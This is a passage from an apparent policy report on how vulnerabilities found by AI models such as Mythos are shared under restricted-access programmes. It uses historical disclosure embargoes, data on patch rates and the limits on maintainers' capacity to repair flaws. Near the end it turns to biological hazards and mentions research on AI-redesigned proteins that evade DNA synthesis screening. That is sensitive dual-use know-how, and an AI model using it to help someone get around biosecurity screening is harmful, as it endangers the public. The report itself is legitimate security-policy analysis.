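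In the section's model, m therefore depends on the number of warnings. If a hospital can act on ten warnings in 60 days and receives fifty, m cannot be higher than 0.2. Each warning a partner sends also makes it harder for the hospital to act on warnings from other partners. Limiting warnings to the few most serious flaws may then prevent more harm than finding more recipients. Warnings that take little work to act on, such as an instruction to switch off one feature, would also keep m higher than warnings that require new software.

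The older models also assume that a vendor wants to patch a flaw once it knows about it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that, because flaws are now cheap to find, the important figure is the share of known flaws that a vendor fixes before shipping a product. Buyers usually cannot see that figure, so a careful vendor may struggle to charge more than a careless one. Confidentiality about unfixed flaws makes the problem worse. However, a vendor could publish the share it has fixed without identifying the remaining flaws.

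Evidence from Glasswing partly addresses the concern about capacity. Mosk found that companies with early access to Mythos, which are some of the world's largest technology companies, fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the jump in disclosures. Mosk could not observe whether their customers installed the patches. The result suggests that T need not rise for a well-staffed vendor, but it does not show the same for volunteer maintainers or small hospitals.

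Mosk's results also bear on Kannan and Telang's idea that hackers try less hard when defenders search more. Relative to Chinese firms, Glasswing companies saw a fall of about 70 per cent in the chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when the company disclosed it. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and the chance fell mainly because the companies disclosed many extra flaws that nobody was exploiting. Defenders may have found some of those before attackers could, but the figures do not show that attackers tried less hard.

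Attackers may have moved to other software, as independent researchers did. After Glasswing began, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Mosk has no comparable data on where attackers search. If attackers moved in the same way, r would fall for software the partners had searched and rise for other software.

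Attackers and defenders may also look for different flaws. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which models payments to outside researchers, identifies this as a weak point in such work, because RAND attributed its low rediscovery rates partly to the two sides using different techniques to look for different flaws. If that is still true, r is lower than an estimate based on duplicate reports among defenders, and silence is safer. If both sides now rely on similar AI models, their searches may overlap much more.

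The same work shows how easily the choice of numbers can determine the answer. Its initial assumptions set attackers' profits so high that attackers won most races to find a flaw, although in practice they exploit only a few per cent of disclosed flaws. When the profits were lowered to more plausible levels, the measures that bug bounty platforms use to discourage spam went from harmful to helpful at the chosen settings. A partner deciding whether to send a warning has the same difficulty, because it can rarely measure r. It can usually judge m better, because it can ask the recipients what they would be able to do.

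## What happened when earlier software flaws were shared with only some defenders?

Three of the best-known attempts to share a serious flaw with only some defenders ended sooner than planned. The secret came out two days early with Heartbleed in 2014, six days early with Meltdown and Spectre in 2018, and 17 days early with a flaw in the internet's address system in 2008. The companies that knew had weeks or months to prepare, while many others had little or no warning. By contrast, a private mailing list for Linux distributors has published membership rules and keeps flaws secret for at most 14 days.

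| Case | Who knew before the public | Who chose them | Length of silence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | 16 experts, then about 150 vendors | The finder and a colleague, then a coordination centre | 14 weeks until the patch, then 13 days for the details | The details leaked |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Google, the maintainers, a few large web companies, some Linux distributors | Nobody overall | At least 17 days | A second finder reported the flaw |
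| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Chip makers, large software and cloud companies, some of their customers | Google's researchers and the chip makers | About seven months | Outsiders noticed the patches being prepared |
| linux-distros list | Distributors that meet the membership rules | The list's owner, after public discussion | At most 14 days | The person who reported the flaw must publish it |

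### The DNS flaw

The domain name system (DNS) translates a web address into the numerical address of the computer that hosts the site. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a new way to make DNS servers store false answers, so someone typing in a bank's address could land on a criminal's site. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so many vendors' products shared it.

Kaminsky and a colleague, Paul Vixie, secretly gathered leading DNS experts, including people from the US government, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. Sixteen researchers met on 31 March and agreed to release patches for every product at the same time, eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* reported. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find flaws work with vendors, then contacted about 150 vendors. According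 to Faber's *Responsible Disclosure* (2008), CERT/CC's first message gave no details and only asked which vendors had written their own DNS software, and a second message explained the flaw and the timetable.

The flaw stayed secret for the 14 weeks until the patches came out on 8 July. If each of 150 recipients had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of no leak would have been about 22 per cent. One case cannot establish the true leak rate, and a vendor that received only the first message had little to leak.

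The patch made servers send their queries from random ports, which are numbered channels. Attackers had previously needed to guess one number out of 65,536. They now had to guess the port too, which raised the number of combinations to about a billion. One DNS program had used random ports since 1999, so the patch probably revealed less about Kaminsky's method than most patches would. He planned to withhold the details until 7 August to give people a month to install the patch.

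This second period of silence failed when the details leaked on 21 July. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought too many people knew the details for them to stay secret, and that other experts who knew the general idea were bound to speculate. Attack code appeared two days after the leak, and there were confirmed attacks by 30 July. Of the servers Faber monitored, 62 per cent were vulnerable at the start. That share fell by about ten points in the first week and eight points a week after that, so close to half were probably still exposed when the details leaked.

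Faber concluded that the long wait before the patch had added minimal risk and that the planned month of secrecy after it would have been enough. He worked for the organisation that ran the coordination, but his patching figures come from network traffic. A quarter of the servers were still vulnerable after a month, which limited what keeping the details secret could achieve.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts web traffic. It let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. Google had found it by 21 March 2014 and told OpenSSL's maintainers on 1 April. A Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently on 3 April, according to a Sydney Morning Herald timeline summarised in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed* (bennyboy64). Codenomicon registered the address heartbleed.com two days later (Solar Designer, 2014,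 *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*).

Finland's national cybersecurity centre reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 7 April, and OpenSSL published its advisory a couple of hours later. The second report probably prompted the early release, since it showed that more than one group knew about the flaw. Two teams had found it within about two weeks of each other, long before AI made such searches easier.

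No stated rule seems to have determined who was told early. Akamai, Facebook and Cloudflare patched their own services before the public knew, according to the security company Secunia (Information Security Buzz, 2014). The next day, contributors to a public security mailing list disagreed about who had told Cloudflare. Red Hat warned four other distributors of open-source operating systems a few hours before the flaw became public, while Ubuntu and Gentoo were still trying to get a warning. Amazon, by then a major cloud provider, had not been told.

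Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, one of the four, described his team rushing to build updates while still trying to find out how much an attacker could steal. He wrote that the handling was "really not the best disclosure". Google had also not told rivals such as Yahoo, which Willy Susilo of the University of Wollongong called "very selfish" in the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*.

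There is a good argument for telling companies such as Akamai and Cloudflare first. They carry traffic for many websites, so one early patch protects many organisations that know nothing about the flaw. But the same argument applied to Amazon, which was not told early. Early access seems to have depended more on who knew whom than on who could protect the most people.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were design flaws in computer processors that let a program read memory it should not have been able to see, such as another customer's data on the same cloud server. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017. It normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes a flaw. After consulting the companies, it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech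 Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

The chip makers decided which customers to tell, and when. Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, told the Senate that Arm had within ten days informed customers who design their own processors, but had waited until January to tell those who use its finished designs, because Arm would be writing their fixes. In a letter to a House committee, Intel (2018) said that it had given some computer manufacturers and cloud providers what they needed to install the fixes, on condition that they agreed to keep it confidential until 9 January. That agreement resembles the confidentiality clause in a restricted access programme, but it had an end date.

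The embargo ended on 3 January, after outsiders worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. SecurityWeek reported that the news surprised DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, which complained about the embargo. CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency response team, also learned of the flaws that day. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government beforehand, although some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had known about the flaws. In letters to the companies, the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) raised the possibility that a foreign government had exploited the flaws, but cited no evidence of this.

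Two weeks before the Senate sent its letters, Intel told the House committee in a letter that it planned to brief governments before 9 January and knew of no attacks. It argued that telling critical infrastructure operators earlier would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. Intel was right about writing the fixes, but earlier notice would have sped up installing them. Thune and Representative Greg Walden made that objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), warning that late notice increases the risk for companies that must test patches extensively.

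Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the Senate that the process was "reasonably successful" but that the companies had put too much weight on preventing early disclosure (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He listed patches that caused new problems. Some Windows updates stopped computers with AMD processors from starting, and one for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. He attributed the problems to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to lack of time. Microsoft had known about the flaws well before the public did, so secrecy towards outsiders does not explain its mistakes, although a wider group of testers might have caught some of them.

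The criticism changed how companies disclosed flaws. When a fourth variant emerged later in 2018, Arm notified the affected users of its finished designs about a month before publication and also told the US government in advance.

### The linux-distros list

Linux distributors package the operating system with other open-source software and send their users updates. If a flaw becomes public before a distributor has prepared an update, its users are exposed. The linux-distros list, hosted by the Openwall project, gives distributors private advance notice of flaws.

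Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, members may use advance notice of a flaw only to prepare fixes for their users. They may not tell their customers or the rest of their organisation about the flaw, or release an unexplained fix. In rare, extreme cases they may protect the systems their users most depend on, if the change reveals as little as possible. A member that leaks information must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, and then investigate. These rules would not have let a member secure its own commercial services first, as some companies did with Heartbleed.

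The embargo may last 14 days at most, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. A 2012 revision allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, but the current limit is again 14. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it too, but may withhold exploit code for up to another 30 days. The deadline applies whether or not a patch exists, according to Linux kernel documentation quoted on oss-security, the public list where these reports appear.

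The 14 days are mostly for preparing updates from an existing fix, so the limit is less harsh than it would be if it began when someone found the flaw. Openwall encourages people to report flaws to the software's maintainers first so that a fix is ready, and requires this for flaws in the Linux kernel.

The list's owner, Solar Designer, considers applications in public. Applicants need at least a year's record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, and someone already trusted must vouch for them. In April 2014, less than three weeks after Heartbleed, Amazon's version of Linux joined, but a small distributor, Qlustar, did not. Solar Designer had written on oss-security that he was not convinced membership would help Qlustar's users much. In Roland (2014), *Request for linux-distros list membership*, Qlustar's representative thanked him for his "fair reasoning"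 and said he might reapply. One polite email is weak evidence, but the contrast with the anger over Heartbleed suggests that people accept exclusion more readily when they know the criteria.

In a 2023 discussion, Solar Designer worried that people using a list meant to be private only temporarily thought it was permanently private. He said he didn't know how to correct this reliably.

### What practitioners concluded

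CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure warns, in the chapter *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, that a leak becomes likely when a flaw is shared with very many recipients, even if each is trustworthy. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and believes it still missed some. If each vendor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 81 per cent. CERT/CC recommends keeping embargoes short, because limiting the number of recipients often means leaving out vendors whose products have the flaw.

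The record is more reassuring than that calculation. Manion testified that he knew of only "a few leaks" by notified organisations across CERT/CC's 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He may not have known about every leak, and few people would bother to leak an obscure flaw. Still, CERT/CC usually told more organisations than the companies handling Meltdown did, and Manion was comfortable with the results.

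In the order he described, the companies that can write the fix hear about a flaw first, followed by those that build the affected software into their products. In rare cases, large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and ISACs should also hear before the public. The small hospital would usually be outside these groups, but its sector's ISAC could at least have accurate advice ready for it on the day the flaw is published.

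FIRST, an international association of security response teams, also recommends considering a limited public notice before the patch. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) suggests that the notice name the affected product, the worst possible effect and where to find the coming advisory, without revealing the type of flaw. OpenSSL did this in April 2016, giving users five days to prepare for fixes to a set of serious flaws.

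CERT/CC warns in its guide that knowing which component has a flaw can be enough for a determined person to find it, as the DNS case suggests. A few days' notice is a reasonable compromise when a patch is ready, but months of notice would give attackers much longer to search.

FIRST also lists failing to arrange NDAs with companies further down the supply chain as a cause of poor communication. An NDA can help information spread, because a vendor may be more willing to tell another company about a flaw if that company has promised to keep it secret until the patch is released. A clause that stops a finder from telling anyone hinders that spread.

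### What carries over to AI programmes

Each of the three famous cases involved one flaw or a small family of related flaws, and many of the affected vendors were easy to identify. AI programmes uncover thousands of unrelated flaws in software with many different owners. In a letter of 13 May 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) noted that more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with Mythos were unpatched when it announced the model. The signatories included Gottheimer, who wrote to Anthropic five days later, and Bob Latta, one of the committee leaders who questioned the companies about Meltdown in 2018. The members asked the National Cyber Director to identify contractual restrictions on sharing evaluations of new AI capabilities, and any confidentiality barriers to coordination between developers, maintainers and infrastructure operators.

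Secret meetings and a shared patch date will not work on this scale. Sixteen experts can't meet about every flaw, and Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle even the multi-vendor cases of 2018. *Multiparty CVD* describes CERT/CC's closest precedent, a set of similar encryption errors in more than 23,000 Android apps, for which CERT/CC had to deal with thousands of vendors. The chapter also cites research that found the main difficulty in warning website owners in bulk was working out whom to contact.

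A stolen email in 2008 could have exposed one flaw, whereas a thief who breaks into an AI developer's or partner's records today might find hundreds. CERT/CC's practice of sending details only to those who need them therefore matters more now. However, most flaws found by AI are less important than Heartbleed, and fewer people will try to guess them. The famous cases probably make embargoes look leakier than they usually are, because people remember the ones that went wrong.

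Confidentiality still needs an end date when a programme handles thousands of flaws. Intel's customers knew when their duty of confidentiality would end, and members of linux-distros know this too. Public accounts of Glasswing's launch terms mention no such date. Nobody can negotiate thousands of dates separately, so a programme needs a default. The programme could not copy the 14-day limit of linux-distros, because many flaws found by AI wait months for a volunteer to write a patch, and publishing them before then would expose everyone who runs the software. A limit that starts when the patch is ready would avoid that problem, but would not help the small hospital during the months before.

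The linux-distros rule against using advance notice for private advantage is also worth keeping. A partner that finds a flaw in open-source software could fix its own copy and tell nobody, leaving other users as exposed as Amazon was before Heartbleed became public. Anthropic's May 2026 permissions let the partner warn the maintainer but do not require it to. A requirement to warn the maintainer would apply to each finding separately, so it would not depend on central coordination that thousands of flaws would overwhelm.

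## What do the rules mean for organisations without access?

Organisations outside the programmes now seem to be held back more by a lack of staff and time to fix software than by the confidentiality rules. Large banks were passing some information to smaller ones even before Anthropic loosened its terms in May 2026, though there is little public evidence of similar sharing in other sectors. In open-source software, fixes lag far behind reports even when Anthropic contacts the maintainers itself and no partner's confidentiality clause applies. The rules matter most for urgent flaws that have no patch, because a small hospital may be able to protect itself in minutes if someone tells it what to switch off.

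### The banking case

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named, but Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported on 12 May that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access. Its unnamed sources said the larger banks were helping to inform smaller ones so that they could prepare their systems, and were sharing data on their findings.

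Quartz, like Reuters, described findings as already reaching smaller banks. American Banker seems to contradict this by describing the May change as the start of formal sharing with them, but that wording comes from AI-generated summary points that editors reviewed. The article itself says only that partners can now pass findings to smaller banks.

The dates suggest that some sharing began under the old terms. Anthropic started telling partners about the new terms in the week of 11 May, and a Reuters report published that Tuesday describes the sharing as already under way. The early warnings may have been too general to breach a confidentiality clause. For example, Reuters' sources mentioned ageing software that its makers no longer support, and a large bank can advise a small one to replace such software without revealing any finding. The other banks may also have signed different agreements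 from JPMorganChase's. Either way, the May change probably allowed banks to share specifics rather than starting the sharing.

It is not known how much the small banks learned. The accounts come from people familiar with the large banks' work, and none of the three reports quotes a small bank that received a warning. Nobody appears to have published how many banks were warned, what the warnings contained or whether anyone acted on them.

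A community bank may not be able to do much with a warning. Such banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and their executives want regulators to set standards for the extra risk (Ni, 2026, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*). If the flaw is in a vendor's product, the bank has to wait for the vendor's patch. According to TechInformed, customers in this position need to find out who is responsible for the fix, what workaround exists, which systems are exposed and how to verify that the risk has fallen. A large bank's warning could identify the product and a workaround, but the small bank would still need the vendor for the rest.

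The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the main trade association for community banks, has concentrated on general preparation. In June, it published a security guide, written by community bankers, that covers closer checks on vendors and the testing of plans for responding to an attack (ICBA, 2026). It also welcomed an executive order that recognises community banks as critical infrastructure and directs federal agencies to promote access to AI security tools. A week later, it asked the Senate to recognise the banks' role in new AI policies. ICBA's announcements of the guide and the Senate statement do not mention partners' confidentiality terms.

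Organisations that have Anthropic's permission to share information can still have other reasons not to. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank which reports vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

### Hospitals and regulators abroad

There is less evidence from healthcare. In May, Becker's Hospital Review reported that health system leaders hoped to join Glasswing and that the new terms could lead to more discussion with the sector. Anthropic's June expansion included healthcare organisations, but a small hospital without access would benefit only if one of those organisations warned it about a flaw or its software vendor fixed the flaw.

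The health sector's ISAC passed on an urgent warning about BeyondTrust's software in July, so a channel for such warnings exists, but the alert does not show that a Glasswing partner's finding went through it. Neither the health ISAC nor its counterpart in finance appears to have published a count of warnings that came from restricted models. Such warnings may still have been shared, because both bodies send many alerts only to their members.

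Outside the United States, the first complaint was about access. The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026), a Financial Times report, said that most organisations with the model were American, which left companies and regulators elsewhere worried about uneven protection. Anthropic had agreed to give high-level briefings to some of them, including the European Commission. It had also agreed, at the White House's request, not to distribute the model more widely. In mid-May, therefore, Anthropic could change its contracts to help outside organisations while wider access was on hold. Two weeks later, it expanded access to about 150 more organisations, after what it described as close collaboration with partners, the security industry, maintainers and the US government.

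A high-level briefing can persuade a regulator that banks are at risk, but it does not identify which systems any bank needs to fix. Nor do the regulators' public statements. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told British financial firms to take "active steps" in five areas, including patching and supplier risks, but imposed no new rules. American Banker noted at the time that no US financial regulator had published anything comparable.

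In late August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the most immediate concern for the global financial system. He asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through shared technology (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Because banks share technology, one partner's warning could also protect many of them.

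International Monetary Fund officials warned that attackers may target poorer countries, where defences are weaker. The May terms let a partner warn a bank in any country, but a partner such as a large American bank is more likely to know whom to call at a community bank in Ohio than at one in Ghana.

### Reports and repairs in open-source software

The best figures on repair come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Its dashboard for 2 November 2026 gives the number of findings at each stage, starting with candidates, which are possible flaws that may still be unchecked.

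| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
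| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The 629 patches are 12 per cent of the reports and under 2 per cent of the candidates. The share of reports is a fairer measure of the maintainers' progress, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and some candidates will turn out not to be flaws.

According to Anthropic's May update, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14 per cent. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period before publication, that some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them, and that the reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. By November, fewer of the early reports should still have been within the 90-day period, but the overall share of flaws patched had not risen.

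The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the November figure covers flaws of every severity. Anthropic had also sent many of the reports only recently, so the share patched will probably rise. A better test would be the share of reports more than 90 days old that maintainers have patched.

About 4,100 confirmed findings did not go out through the reviewed route. Some duplicate known bugs, but many are still in Anthropic's queue, where they are delayed before the maintainer has any work to do.

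A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and the dashboard does not measure installation. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, which are publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

The ledger behind the dashboard lists 7,349 findings individually, and VulnCheck counted 217 of them as fixed. According to Poireault, 4,866 of the rest are with maintainers and 193 are not yet reported. The others are duplicates or withdrawn.

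The ledger withholds details until the disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch becomes available. If the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only then, the November count would exclude patches released after about 18 September.

That delay may not account for the whole gap. The number marked as fixed rose by only 15 between early September and early November. If the delay alone explained the difference from 629, maintainers would have had to release around 400 patches in the last six or seven weeks, after releasing about 15 in the previous eight. This is possible, since reports were rising fast, but Anthropic may also be slow to update individual entries. VulnCheck observes that the ledger changes only in occasional large batches.

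VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217, the number of repairs outsiders can look up in the ledger, is too low. VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about twice as many. A CVE does not prove that a patch exists, but most maintainers avoid publishing one before they have a fix, so 629 is probably closer to the true number of repairs.

### Flaws that partners found in their own products

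Partners' results are much larger and much harder to check. CNA reported that Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, so the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the survey data came from 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings differently.

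An outsider can check an open-source finding by reading the code, the patch or the maintainer's reply. Daniel Stenberg could publicly reject 19 of Anthropic's reports about curl because he maintains the program. Most partners' code is private, so only the partner can say whether a flaw was real and whether anyone has fixed it. The survey figures include no count of patches, and there is no public ledger for partners' findings. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a repair rate for partners' software to compare with the 12 per cent for open-source software.

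Companies may also count differently. Palo Alto Networks' advisory of 13 May listed 26 vulnerabilities covering 75 individual defects, so a survey could record either number for the same work. Adding 129,000 to the open-source total would mix counts that different people made in different ways.

Two partners published enough to show how flaws get fixed when the organisation that finds them owns the code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Because it owns the code, it did not have to find a maintainer, persuade anyone that the flaws were real or agree an embargo with another organisation. Firefox normally updates itself, so a small hospital that used it could be protected without knowing about Glasswing.

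Palo Alto Networks also controlled its own code, and it knew of no attacks on the flaws when it disclosed them. But some of its customers have to schedule updates to firewalls and other equipment themselves, and they can learn from the public advisory that the update is urgent. Confidentiality clauses did not keep outside organisations from getting the fix in either case.

Other companies have also fixed their own code quickly. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used a generally available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say how many the product had found, so the share patched is unknown. It attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas volunteers usually have to fix open-source flaws that someone else reports.

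### The maintainers' workload

By November Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight per project. A company with a security team could manage that many, but they could take a volunteer with a full-time job months of evenings, and Anthropic is only one of the groups sending reports. According to Epoch AI, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

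Better reports reduce maintainers' work. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that the AI reports of 18 months earlier had been appalling, but that Anthropic's "were as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. Those reports save maintainers the most time, but they also need the most careful handling because the exploit would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

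Help Net Security also describes a test of an early version of Anthropic's free scanner. Penetration testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Stenberg's experience with curl was much worse. This may be partly because the testers checked whether each flaw was real, while Stenberg also had to decide whether it mattered given how people use his program.

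Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a shortage of human reviewers. The scanner is meant to bypass that shortage, so the projects that sign up do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service also favours established projects with many users. An overloaded volunteer who maintains a small imaging library would fit neither description.

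Unchecked reports from the scanner do not start a 90-day deadline, so maintainers do not have to publish flaws they have had no time to examine. But a real flaw could then stay private for a long time without anyone breaking a rule. If Anthropic later validates the report, a 90-day period may begin then. In the meantime, a Glasswing partner that had found the same flaw could choose to warn other users, possibly before the maintainer has opened the report.

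Money could pay for more repair work, but most of Anthropic's support has come as credits for using its models. At launch it promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it set up a fund with a further $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Anthropic recognises that volunteer projects may lack people as well as resources. Many partners now use the model to write patches, so credits can help with repair, but they cannot pay a maintainer to review a patch, test it on old systems and deal with users whose software it breaks.

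### What wider access can change

The shortage of access has eased since the spring. In October Anthropic opened Defense Access to security teams at businesses, nonprofits and universities, and to maintainers, smaller security firms and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, according to Help Net Security. The small hospital could now apply and, if accepted, use the model to check whether a flaw affected its copy of the imaging software and to look for signs of an attack. It would not need a large hospital to do the analysis, but it might still need the large hospital's warning to know where to look.

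Access to Mythos helps only organisations with staff who have time to work with it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a Glasswing launch partner, told Reuters that his team spent a weekend working out how best to use the model before looking for any bugs. If a leading security company needed that long, a hospital with two people in its IT department is unlikely to get much from the model without help.

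Cost is another barrier. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. Staff and money are more plausible obstacles for small banks than a lack of processing power, which one of Reuters' sources also cited, because customers use the model through cloud services and do not run it on their own machines.

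An opinion article in American Banker objected that about 50 organisations could not represent the financial system, since community banks, credit unions and payment processors were mostly left out. But thousands of small banks run the same few products, so giving each bank its own access may be a poor use of effort. Scanning each product once at the vendor would protect every bank that uses it. Many of the partners added in June were vendors, and Anthropic later decided to let security companies build Mythos 5 into their products, which also reaches small organisations indirectly.

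Direct access matters more where nobody else will look at the code. A regional bank may have written its own payment software, or a water company may run control programs that a contractor built years ago. Warnings from partners will not cover those systems. In October Anthropic announced a programme for this kind of problem. It sends engineers as well as models to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Sending engineers suggests that access to a model is not enough. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

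### The tightest limit

Open-source maintainers are now limited mainly by their capacity to fix flaws. They have patched only 12 per cent of those that Anthropic reported, and some had asked it to send fewer. Partners' confidentiality clauses cannot explain the low patch rate, because Anthropic did not need a partner's permission to report these flaws. Allowing more partners to report flaws could add to the backlog unless they also check their findings and offer patches.

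Vendors write most of the patches that small banks, hospitals and utilities need, but these organisations struggle to install them. The think tank IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this the last mile and notes that patching disrupts work at hospitals and public utilities that are already short of resources. Jessica Ji of CSET made the same point in IT Brew about critical infrastructure. Even large banks told Reuters that they were having to fix in days what might once have taken weeks, and that they might need to take systems offline more often.

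New findings can matter even to organisations that already have more known vulnerabilities than they can fix. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, overstated the case when he told Fortune (2026) that finding more would not change anything because companies already had "a pile of them that we just don't fix". A backlog is dangerous mainly because of the few flaws that attackers will use, and new findings can change which ones those are. VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on only 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. A small hospital that cannot install every update needs to know which ones to install first, so good warnings become more valuable as the backlog grows.

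Limited repair capacity is therefore a poor reason to keep a broad confidentiality clause. Training staff and replacing old equipment cost money and take years, while a developer can remove a clause in a week. Some protective steps also need almost no capacity. If the large hospital knows that switching off one import feature would block an attack on the imaging software, the small hospital could do the same within an afternoon of being told, but until a patch exists, the contract may be the only thing preventing the large hospital from telling it.

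## Does the answer change for biological hazards?

The answer changes for hazards that nobody can fix. Secrecy about a software flaw only has to last until users have installed a patch. If a model shows a researcher how to make a virus spread more easily, there is no equivalent patch. A vaccine or treatment may take years, and the information stays dangerous in the meantime. But some findings in biology are flaws in software or company procedures, which their owners can fix. One of the best-documented cases was a flaw of this kind, a gap in the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

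### Hazards without a patch

The longer a secret has to be kept, the more likely it is to leak. In the earlier model of the imaging software, each organisation that received a warning had a 0.001 per cent chance per day of leaking it. With 50 recipients, the chance of a leak is about 3 per cent over a 60-day embargo and about 84 per cent over ten years. The daily risk might fall as people moved on to other things, but information about a hazard that has to stay secret for years should go to far fewer recipients than a warning about a software flaw.

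Fewer recipients could act on the warning, too. The small hospital can switch off an import feature, but it has no comparable protection against a new pathogen. Those who can act are mainly vaccine developers, disease surveillance laboratories and companies that sell DNA or laboratory equipment. Among almost everyone else, the share able to protect themselves (m in the model) is close to zero, so warning them mostly adds to the risk of a leak.

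On the other hand, knowledge of a biological hazard is harder to use than a software exploit, which an attacker can run from anywhere. Someone with a dangerous biological design still needs a laboratory, materials and skill. AI may be lowering that barrier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, describes a model that outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and can give operational support on others.

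A dangerous genetic change that researchers keep secret may still evolve in a wild virus, and surveillance laboratories that don't know what to look for would be slower to notice it. This is the main reason for telling at least some people about a hazard that has no remedy.

### How researchers fixed a gap in DNA screening

Laboratories often order DNA by sending a sequence to a synthesis company, which uses software to compare each order with known hazards. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that it looks unfamiliar to the screening software but may still work the same way. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether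 such redesigns could pass screening.

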